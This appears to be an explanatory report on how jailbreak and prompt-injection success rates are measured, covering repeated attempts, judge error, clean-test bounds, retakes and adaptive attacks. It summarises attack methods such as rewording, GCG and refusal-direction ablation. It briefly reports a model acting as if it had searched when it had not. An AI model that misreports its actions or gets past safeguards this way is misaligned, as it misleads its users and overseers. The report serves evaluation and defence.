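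Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on another small model, Vicuna 7B. One wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and the other repeatedly rewords it. When they allowed the story one reply and rewording up to 25, rewording had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack five replies, the story led 66% to 16%. For the second comparison, they also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

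### What an average hides

The formula above assumes that every goal is equally easy to achieve. Suppose two systems both have a one-shot success rate of 1%. In the first, every attempt at every goal has a 1% chance of success, so attackers achieve about 63% of the goals within 100 attempts. In the second, attacks always succeed for 1% of the goals and never for the rest, so attackers achieve 1% of the goals however often they try.

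These systems need different responses. The patchy system's developer can quickly find and repair its weak spots, but the evenly weak system has no particular spot to repair, and a patient attacker will achieve almost any goal against it. Both systems would pass a certification that required a one-shot rate of 1% or less.

For real systems, the expected best-of-*k* rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* across the goals, with a separate *p* for each. For a given one-shot rate, this average is highest when all the goals are equally easy and falls as they become more unequal. Putting the one-shot rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the expected best-of-*k* rate.

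According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%. It would have reached 98% after 20 attempts if every attempt at every goal had a 17.8% chance of success, which suggests that some goals were far harder than others. With the safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A buyer who saw only the 17.8% would not know how much the rate depends on the number of attempts, the safeguards and the environment.

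Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on Llama 2 13B with 49 replies to each request under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except when the randomness was very high, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with the randomness. (The one-shot rate of the smaller 7B model did rise noticeably.) On the 13B model, more randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and 49 attempts are often enough to turn a small chance into a success. Much of the apparent weakness to particular settings therefore came from counting the best of many replies.

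Testers can rarely make thousands of attempts at every goal, so they have to forecast the success rate from fewer. An obvious method is to estimate each goal's *p* from a modest number of attempts and then apply the formula to each goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with 159 harmful requests, three attacks and two models, using 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The forecasts were 12 percentage points too low on average, and none was too high. In one case the forecast was 77% and the actual rate was 93%.

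The method fails because it treats a goal as impossible if no attempt has succeeded so far. If a goal has a 1-in-500 chance of success per attempt, there is an 82% chance that the first 100 attempts will all fail. The method then forecasts zero risk for any number of attempts, when the real chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

Feng and colleagues instead fitted a curve called a beta distribution to the spread of success chances across all the goals. The curve allows some of the goals with no observed successes to have small chances above zero. Under this model, the share of goals with no success after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is small if many goals have chances very close to zero. If α is 0.5 and 40% of goals have had no success after 10 attempts, about 4% will have had none after 1,000. The average error fell from 12 points to 1.7.

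The spread also explains why the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly altered letters and capitals had a lower success rate at first than one that added a specially generated string, but a higher one by 15 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the spread to explain an exception to this kind of power law. Repeated attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than the law allows because the model had no group of requests with a near-zero chance of success.

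Averages also hide which goals an attack achieves. If two versions of an attack each achieve 30% of the goals, an attacker who uses both could achieve anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many goals the two versions have in common. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes papers for typically reporting a rate for each version without this overlap, which readers need to work out the combined figure.

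### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success or report one that did not happen. Let *a* be the true success rate, and let *r* be the rate that the judge is expected to record. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of the replies and failures make up 1 − *a*, so:

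*r* = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

*a* = (*r* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of real successes (a TPR of 0.90) and 5% of failed attacks (an FPR of 0.05), and marks 6% of all replies as successful attacks. The true success rate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge flags 60, of which about 11 are real successes and 49 are false alarms. False alarms outnumber real successes because far more attacks fail than succeed.

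This judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is above that. The better a system's safeguards, the more likely judge error is to make them look worse than they are.

The correction requires the judge's error rates, which Lee and colleagues estimate by having people label a sample of replies the judge has also graded. Small mistakes in these estimates matter a great deal when successes are rare. In the example above, if the FPR were really 0.04, the true rate would be 2.3%, about double. If it were 0.06, the true rate would be zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely separates successes from failures, because the denominator, TPR − FPR, is then close to zero.

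A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge grades every system. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems, each with a true success rate of 0.5. The judge grades 80% of replies correctly on both. On system A, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and it records a success rate of 0.46. On system B, it labels replies harmful more readily, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and it records 0.60. A buyer would conclude that A was safer, but the scores differ only because the judge makes different errors on each system's replies.

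The numbers are invented, but real judges do behave this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked more vulnerable than Claude Haiku under one judge (40% against 24%) and less vulnerable under another (36% against 64%). A judge's error rates on one model therefore may not hold for another.

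The judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may produce garbled replies that the judge misreads as harmful. Any such mistakes make the attack look stronger than it is.

Repeated attempts make judge error worse, because each failed attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly marks a fraction *f* of failures as successes, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even if every attempt failed, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count 39.5% of the goals as achieved after 50 attempts, and a judge with a 5% rate would count 92%. A judge accurate enough for one-shot scoring can therefore be useless for best-of-*k* scoring, so testers need to check its accuracy on the whole procedure, including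 any step that selects the best reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels and found that the attack with the highest apparent success rate, which relied on mass sampling, actually had the lowest.

### Requests that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mislead if the list of requests is flawed. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests on a single attempt, and with over 80% in some categories. Rates that high mean either that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless.

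Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one in the adult content category that asked for tips on using dating apps. They compared the ten political requests with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as producing campaign posts, without giving it enough detail to do so. Chu and colleagues had concluded that OpenAI's models were most vulnerable on politics, with success rates above 80%. That conclusion doesn't hold, because a model that answers a permitted request has not failed.

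The 0.83 for plain repetition and the 0.88 for the best jailbreak come from the same 160 requests. Some of the successes in each figure are probably ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which leaves less room for a real jailbreak to score higher than repetition.

Comparisons between categories have a further problem, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A system might fail more often on adult content than on hate speech only because the test-writer chose requests of unequal difficulty. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use, in proportion to how often people make each request. A higher rate would then mean that the system gives harmful replies to a larger share of the requests it receives in that category.

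### Where the argument applies and what testers should report

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize only red-teaming that produces rates for comparison, not red-teaming that simply looks for faults. The retailer, for example, did not need to know the exact probability that the review attack would succeed in order to restrict its email tool. The researchers' framework covers attacks made through prompts and would need a different set-up for attacks that alter a model's weights.

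Their position paper is built on a handful of worked cases. The algebra holds for any system, and the cases show that prominent studies have made these mistakes, but the paper doesn't estimate what share of published comparisons would change if researchers corrected the mistakes. The models they re-tested are also several generations old, so the 20% and 83% figures don't indicate how current systems perform.

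They recommend that testers define what they are measuring, ideally with a probabilistic threat model, and compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities. Testers should check that complying with each request would count as a successful attack under their criteria. They should also publish the judge's error rates for each system and attack, and correct the success rates where those errors differ significantly.

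Nguyen and colleagues would add a curve showing how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Unlike a single figure, the curve would distinguish a system that is evenly weak from one that is weak only in places. It would also let a regulator choose the number of attempts that matches the attackers it is worried about, instead of accepting the number the developer used.

Testers have to plan from the start to record the outcome of every attempt, because otherwise nobody can later convert a best-of-50 rate into a one-shot rate or work out how many successes were false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed published studies and found that many defined the success rate ambiguously and left the calculation out of the accompanying code.

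## How much a clean test result proves

After the retailer repaired its agent, the red team repeated all 240 original attempts and none succeeded. The true attack success rate could still be above zero. An agent that attackers could beat once in every 1,000 attempts would have a 79% chance of withstanding all 240. A regulator that certifies systems on clean results needs to know how high the true rate could be and how often its pass mark would let an unsafe system through.

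### The bound from zero successes

Suppose, as before, that every attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, so that *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The larger *p* is, the harder it is to put a clean result down to luck. Statisticians conventionally take the value of *p* that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time and call it the 95% upper bound:

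(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 300 clean attempts, the bound is 0.99%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

The same formula gives the number of clean attempts needed to support a claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean attempts are needed to support a rate below 1%, and 29,956 to support a rate below one in 10,000. For ordinary software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that about three billion clean runs are needed to support a failure rate of one in a billion.

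Kaur compares these numbers with public test sets, such as AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. A clean run on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, which is useful evidence about harms that a weak system would produce fairly often. But a system with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a clean run 59% of the time. Kaur recommends that developers publish the bound instead of only reporting seeing no harmful outputs, since they already have the data to calculate it.

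### False passes and false fails

Suppose a regulator wants to reject systems on which 1% or more of attacks succeed, and passes any system on which 300 attempted attacks all fail. The table shows how often systems with different attack success rates would pass this test and a longer one that allows one successful attack.

| True success rate | Chance of passing: no successes in 300 attempts | Chance of passing: at most one success in 473 attempts |
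|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

The 300-attempt rule rejects 95% of systems at the 1% limit. It also rejects 78% of systems at half that limit and 26% of those at a tenth of it.

Most of the harm from a false pass falls on the victims of fraud or attack, who had no part in the decision. When a model fails wrongly, the developer suffers most because it loses sales and pays for more testing. Its customers also have to wait, and in the meantime they may use an older model with weaker safeguards. A regulator is likely to hear more about false fails, because a developer can easily document its losses from a delay, while nobody can yet name the victims of a false pass.

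The longer test takes 173 more attempts, but it wrongly fails fewer systems and is no more likely to pass a system at the 1% limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which calculates sample sizes for certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, notes that the required number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. Tolerating a successful attack makes sense only if it is minor. A regulator could allow one narrow jailbreak and still fail a system for any universal one.

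The 5% in the table is the chance that a system with a 1% rate will pass. The chance that a system that passed has a 1% rate is a different figure, which depends on the mix of systems developers submit. If half the systems submitted have a rate of 1% and half have 0.1%, about 6% of those that pass the 300-attempt test will have the 1% rate. If nine in ten have the 1% rate, that share rises to 37%.

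Kaur suggests setting the pass mark by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe system with the harm of delaying a safe one. Suppose a regulator judges the first to be 100 times as bad as the second, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should release the system only if the evidence shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of at least 100. If a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 clean attempts when "unsafe" means failing on 1% of attempts, and 92,097 when it means failing on one in 10,000.

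### From a rate to a number of incidents

The expected number of successful attacks is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million attempts would produce about 100 successes. A system that has only passed the 300-attempt test could have a rate close to 1%, in which case a million attempts would produce almost 10,000 successes.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. Most of those queries are not attacks, so a forecast also needs the share that are. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures, leaves this share as an adjustable setting because public collections of jailbreak requests are too small and narrow to model real users. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a service that handles a billion messages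 a day faces a million attempts daily. At a rate of 100 successes per million attempts, 100 attacks succeed each day.

The number of successes is a poor measure of harm without the severity of each one. If all 100 are false refunds, the retailer loses at most £30,000, but one that gives a capable group the missing step in making a biological weapon would far outweigh the other 99.

A regulator could therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. Suppose it expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with such a weapon, and will accept no more than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. The success rate then has to be below about one in 100,000. Supporting that claim would take 300,000 test attempts with no successes, which is three times the number Kaur uses as an illustrative limit on how many testers can run. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, regulators should require other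 kinds of evidence instead of bigger test sets.

### Why the bound fails against real attackers

The bound assumes attempts are independent. Test-writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a system that resists one variation will probably resist the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If *ρ* is 0.1, 300 attempts made from 12 templates with 25 variations each are equivalent to about 88 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. If the variations on each template always succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts are equivalent to only 12, and the bound is 22%.

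The bound also applies only to the mix of attacks that the testers used, as Chouldechova and colleagues' framework implies, whereas a real attacker looks for the attack that works best. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without asking it to write jailbreaks. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's small model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most effective rewording. A test that used only the original wording would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

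Testers can search too, but an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. One such trial can be strong evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds shift ninefold towards safety, because acceptable systems survive 90% of the time and unsafe ones only 10%. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. But testers can't claim the ninefold shift unless they know how often their campaign breaks each kind of system, and to learn that they would have to run it on systems already known to be weak or sound. Kaur finds that developers often have suitable weak models but almost never report the results of such a check.

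A successful attack is also easy to copy. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, because an attacker may need only one. If attempts succeed one time in 10,000 and cost a penny each, the first success costs £100 on average. Once the attacker posts the successful attack online, other people can succeed with it almost every time until the developer blocks it. The number of incidents then depends mainly on how fast the developer notices.

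When an attack has several stages, a clean test result proves less if the attacker keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent attempting a dangerous task in four stages. Testers start it ten times at each stage, and it fails every time. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps the stages it has completed, they support it for only 10 attempts. Someone who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the smaller number is often more realistic.

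### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Several research groups have tried to predict rare failures from small samples. Feng and colleagues' method forecasts what happens when an attacker repeats the same requests, while *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does so for users who send many different ones.

Jones and colleagues first measure each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on a single try. This gives them information even from queries that have not yet produced any harm. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme values follow a regular pattern in many kinds of data, and they assume one in which −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest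 queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

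Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good enough to warn a developer of trouble but too imprecise for a pass mark, because a forecast of one in 10,000 could mean a true risk of one in 1,000. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling enough full replies would have taken too much computation.

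Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful replies using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition needs. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. A reply that the altered copy is 1,000 times more likely to produce counts as one-thousandth of a reply. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have.

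*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long reply, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. Testers can estimate each step from a modest sample. The researchers applied this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they measured excessively long replies, not dangerous ones. They also generated the prompts artificially and warn that the results don't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

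*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses OpenAI's real conversations. The new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model. This also made the tests harder for models to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

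Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst was too low by a factor of 21, for a behaviour where the model used its web browser as a calculator and acted as if it had done a search. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, although they did better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. This threshold is several times higher than the one given by the rule of three, because they did not count on their audit to notice a behaviour with fewer than ten examples. They acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

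In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed power law that Feng and colleagues use. In Biroli's experiments on small open models, the exponent changed as the number of attempts grew. If Biroli's alternative model is right, a forecast that keeps the exponent fixed will eventually understate the attacker's success. The alternative model extrapolated well from 100 attempts to 10,000, but it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

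### Retakes and training to the test

A developer that fails the 300-attempt test could retake it without improving its system. If attacks on the system have a true success rate of 1% and each test uses fresh attacks, the developer has a 5% chance of passing the first time and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. By the fourteenth try, that chance is above 50%.

Capping the number of retakes limits this, and so does making each one harder. Suppose the first test requires 368 clean attempts, the second 437, and every later test 69 more than the one before. A system at the 1% limit then has a 2.5% chance of passing the first test, and the chance halves with each later test. Its chance of ever passing stays below 5%, however many retakes the developer pays for. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a related technique, with bounds that stay valid however often the tester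 checks the results, and finds that this adds little overhead. A regulator can't decide on the retake allowance after seeing the results. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note, a rule chosen at that point needs its own calculation of the error rate.

The regulator also has to know about every attempt. A developer could have several laboratories test a model privately and submit it only to the one where it passed, or build ten versions and submit the one that happened to score best. Kaur recommends registering the harms, sampling plan and decision rule in advance. To cover retakes, the register would also have to include abandoned tests and failed versions.

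Longer tests don't help if the developer knows which attacks they include. The developer can train the model to refuse those 300 attacks, and the model will then pass every time, however often other attacks succeed. Similarly, the retailer's repairs stopped every old attack but not all the new ones. Kaur notes that a model may learn to refuse one phrasing of a request but still comply when someone puts it in the past tense, in another language or in a role-play.

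Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test sets that developers can't see. These held-out tests can show whether a model has merely memorised the public attacks, provided the tests use different techniques as well as different wording. A large gap between the success rates of known and held-out techniques would be a warning sign. Held-out tests can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

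Held-out attacks also become less useful as they are used. A developer needs to see a successful attack to fix the weakness behind it, and after that the attack is no longer held out. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little information each time. Testers can retire the attacks they disclose, but they then need new ones for the next test. New model versions add to the need for new attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack can rise or fall from one version to the next, and advises operators not to rely on the previous version's results.

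## Controlled tests of jailbreak resistance

A controlled test compares several models using the same harmful requests, attacks and judge, so that any difference in the results should come from the models. A good test also includes legitimate requests on similar topics, to count false refusals.

### From public benchmarks to private test sets

Researchers who use the AdvBench list of harmful requests have to pick their own judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) explains that HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two public benchmarks from 2024, each came with a single judge to make results easier to compare. HarmBench's judge is a classifier that checks whether a reply is an unambiguous example of the behaviour requested. StrongREJECT's designers were concerned about "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model appears to comply but gives the attacker nothing useful.

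Developers can train their models on public requests and attacks, so tests that use them lose value over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's older standard safety tests as "relatively saturated", meaning that recent models score too high to be told apart. OpenAI now also uses difficult conversations drawn from real use. For jailbreaks, it had attacker models write a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and it reports the share that each model refuses. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The test excludes the classifiers that surround the model in the product.

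Independent researchers also build large test sets. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study used up to four kinds of attack on each model and a panel of five judges from different companies.

The attacks used in a test need updating as well as the requests, because a small or outdated collection can miss weaknesses that only newer attacks expose. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reran 30 published attacks on ten models using the same procedure, and 20 of the attacks reached a success rate of at least 50% on six or more models.

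### Eight judges and the same 2,080 replies

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to study how researchers decide what counts as a successful attack. Of these papers, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model used as a judge.

The researchers then tested how much the judge matters. They ran two attacks on two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 AdvBench requests, which gave 2,080 replies. One attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal activity to suppress refusals and requires access to its weights.

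Eight judges graded every reply. One only checked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", three were safety classifiers, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 replies to GCG by hand, without seeing the judges' decisions. By these labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

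All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and accepted 10. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies the researcher had labelled successful. The judges therefore agreed mainly on obvious refusals and were least reliable on the cases that determine the success rate.

Wan and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer, scored 0.81. OpenAI's moderation classifier scored 0.21. Of the 58 replies it flagged, only 13 were successes by the human labels, and it missed 35 other successes. The false alarms roughly offset the misses, so its overall success rate of 5.6% was close to the human figure of 4.6%, which shows that a plausible overall rate is weak evidence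 that a judge is accurate.

Two judges ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders. HarmBench's classifier recorded 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's recorded 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the difference recorded by OpenAI's classifier remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. HarmBench's classifier missed many of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's flagged Llama 3's refusals to help with weapons, apparently because they mentioned bombs. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

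The cutoff on a scoring scale can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge. When a version of GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%.

Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as a parody. The researchers' rule depended on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted as harmful if the model agreed to help and gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news had to be capable of causing harm. Another research group could reasonably choose a different rule, so Wan and colleagues ask researchers to publish their criteria and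 to check comparisons with more than one judge.

The human labels are a fallible reference point because they came from one researcher, who could judge some claims better than others and might have accepted a convincing falsehood about an unfamiliar country. The two models are old and small, all the requests were in English, and GCG ran with less computation than in its original study. With only 48 successes, a few changed labels could noticeably shift the results. The choice of judge can reverse a small difference between attacks, but it is unlikely to reverse the gap between ablation and GCG. Under every judge, ablation's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's on each model.

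Franco found similar disagreement among much newer judges. Of 6,840 apparent successes, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Franco counted a jailbreak only if four of the five judges confirmed it, and also published the results under other counting rules. The table covers the two kinds of attack he ran in full on all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
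|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak under every rule. The easiest to jailbreak was Opus 4.8 under the most lenient rule and Fable 5.1 under the stricter ones. In a small manual check of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies began by refusing or objecting and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have marked many of these as safe.

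### What lies behind Scale's cyber results

In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on misuse for cyberattacks, using 1,849 single-message prompts written by people. A language model judged each reply and counted it as a violation if it was suited to attack and specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

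With that many prompts, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either side of 44%, too small to explain the gap between the open-weight model and the closed ones. But Scale does not name the models or the judge alongside these figures, or say how many times it tried each prompt, so nobody could repeat the comparison from that description. If Scale tried each prompt only once, an attacker who reworded refused requests might have a considerably higher success rate.

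The ranking of the best two models would be especially uncertain because a rate under 1% means at most 18 violations. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 100 would produce about 18 false alarms.

The 44% may also understate the danger from the open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) notes that refusal tests examine only the released version, while a determined attacker can train the model further to remove its refusals. Scale's result is more informative about people who use the model without modifying it.

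### The choice of attacker

When an AI model writes the attacks, the result also depends on which model writes them. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, measured this for a different kind of failure. Their attacker models wrote questions about a passage, some with false premises, to trick a target model into an answer the passage did not support. Each attacker wrote 1,500 questions for each target and never saw the replies. Three judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was faithful to the passage. The table gives the share of unfaithful answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

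| Attacker | Target: Llama 3.1 70B | Target: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 13.00% (11.39–14.80) | 10.27% (8.83–11.91) |
| Qwen2 72B | 7.33% (6.12–8.76) | 6.67% (5.51–8.04) |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 6.67% (5.51–8.04) | 7.47% (6.24–8.91) |
| Command R | 5.40% (4.37–6.66) | 5.60% (4.55–6.88) |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.33% (3.41–5.49) | 4.93% (3.95–6.15) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.93% (2.19–3.91) | 4.20% (3.30–5.34) |
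| Gemma 2 27B | 2.20% (1.57–3.07) | 2.53% (1.85–3.46) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.67% (1.13–2.45) | 2.47% (1.79–3.38) |

Against Llama 3.1 70B, the most successful attacker had nearly eight times the success rate of the least successful, a difference well outside the margin of error. That attacker was Phi-3.5 mini, one of the smallest models in the experiment, so testers can't choose an attacker by size alone. The larger target appeared more resistant than the smaller one to some attackers and less resistant to others, though many of those differences are within the margin of error.

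Some of the spread may come from the judges. Individual judge models rated between 0.15% and 18.72% of the larger target's answers as unfaithful. An attacker whose questions confuse the judges would seem stronger than it is.

The experiment did not involve jailbreaks, but Franco's study has the same problem. He attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one open-weight model and, some months later, attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer one. The higher success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 could therefore be partly due to a better attacker. Franco considers the direction of the difference defensible but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he had not yet done so.

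### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Jailbreak tests can use fixed attacks, which are the same for every defence, or adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts to beat a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

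The attacks were refinements of existing methods. In each, the attacker proposes prompts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this cycle in three ways and held a contest for human attackers. They chose whichever method seemed most likely to break each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the judge.

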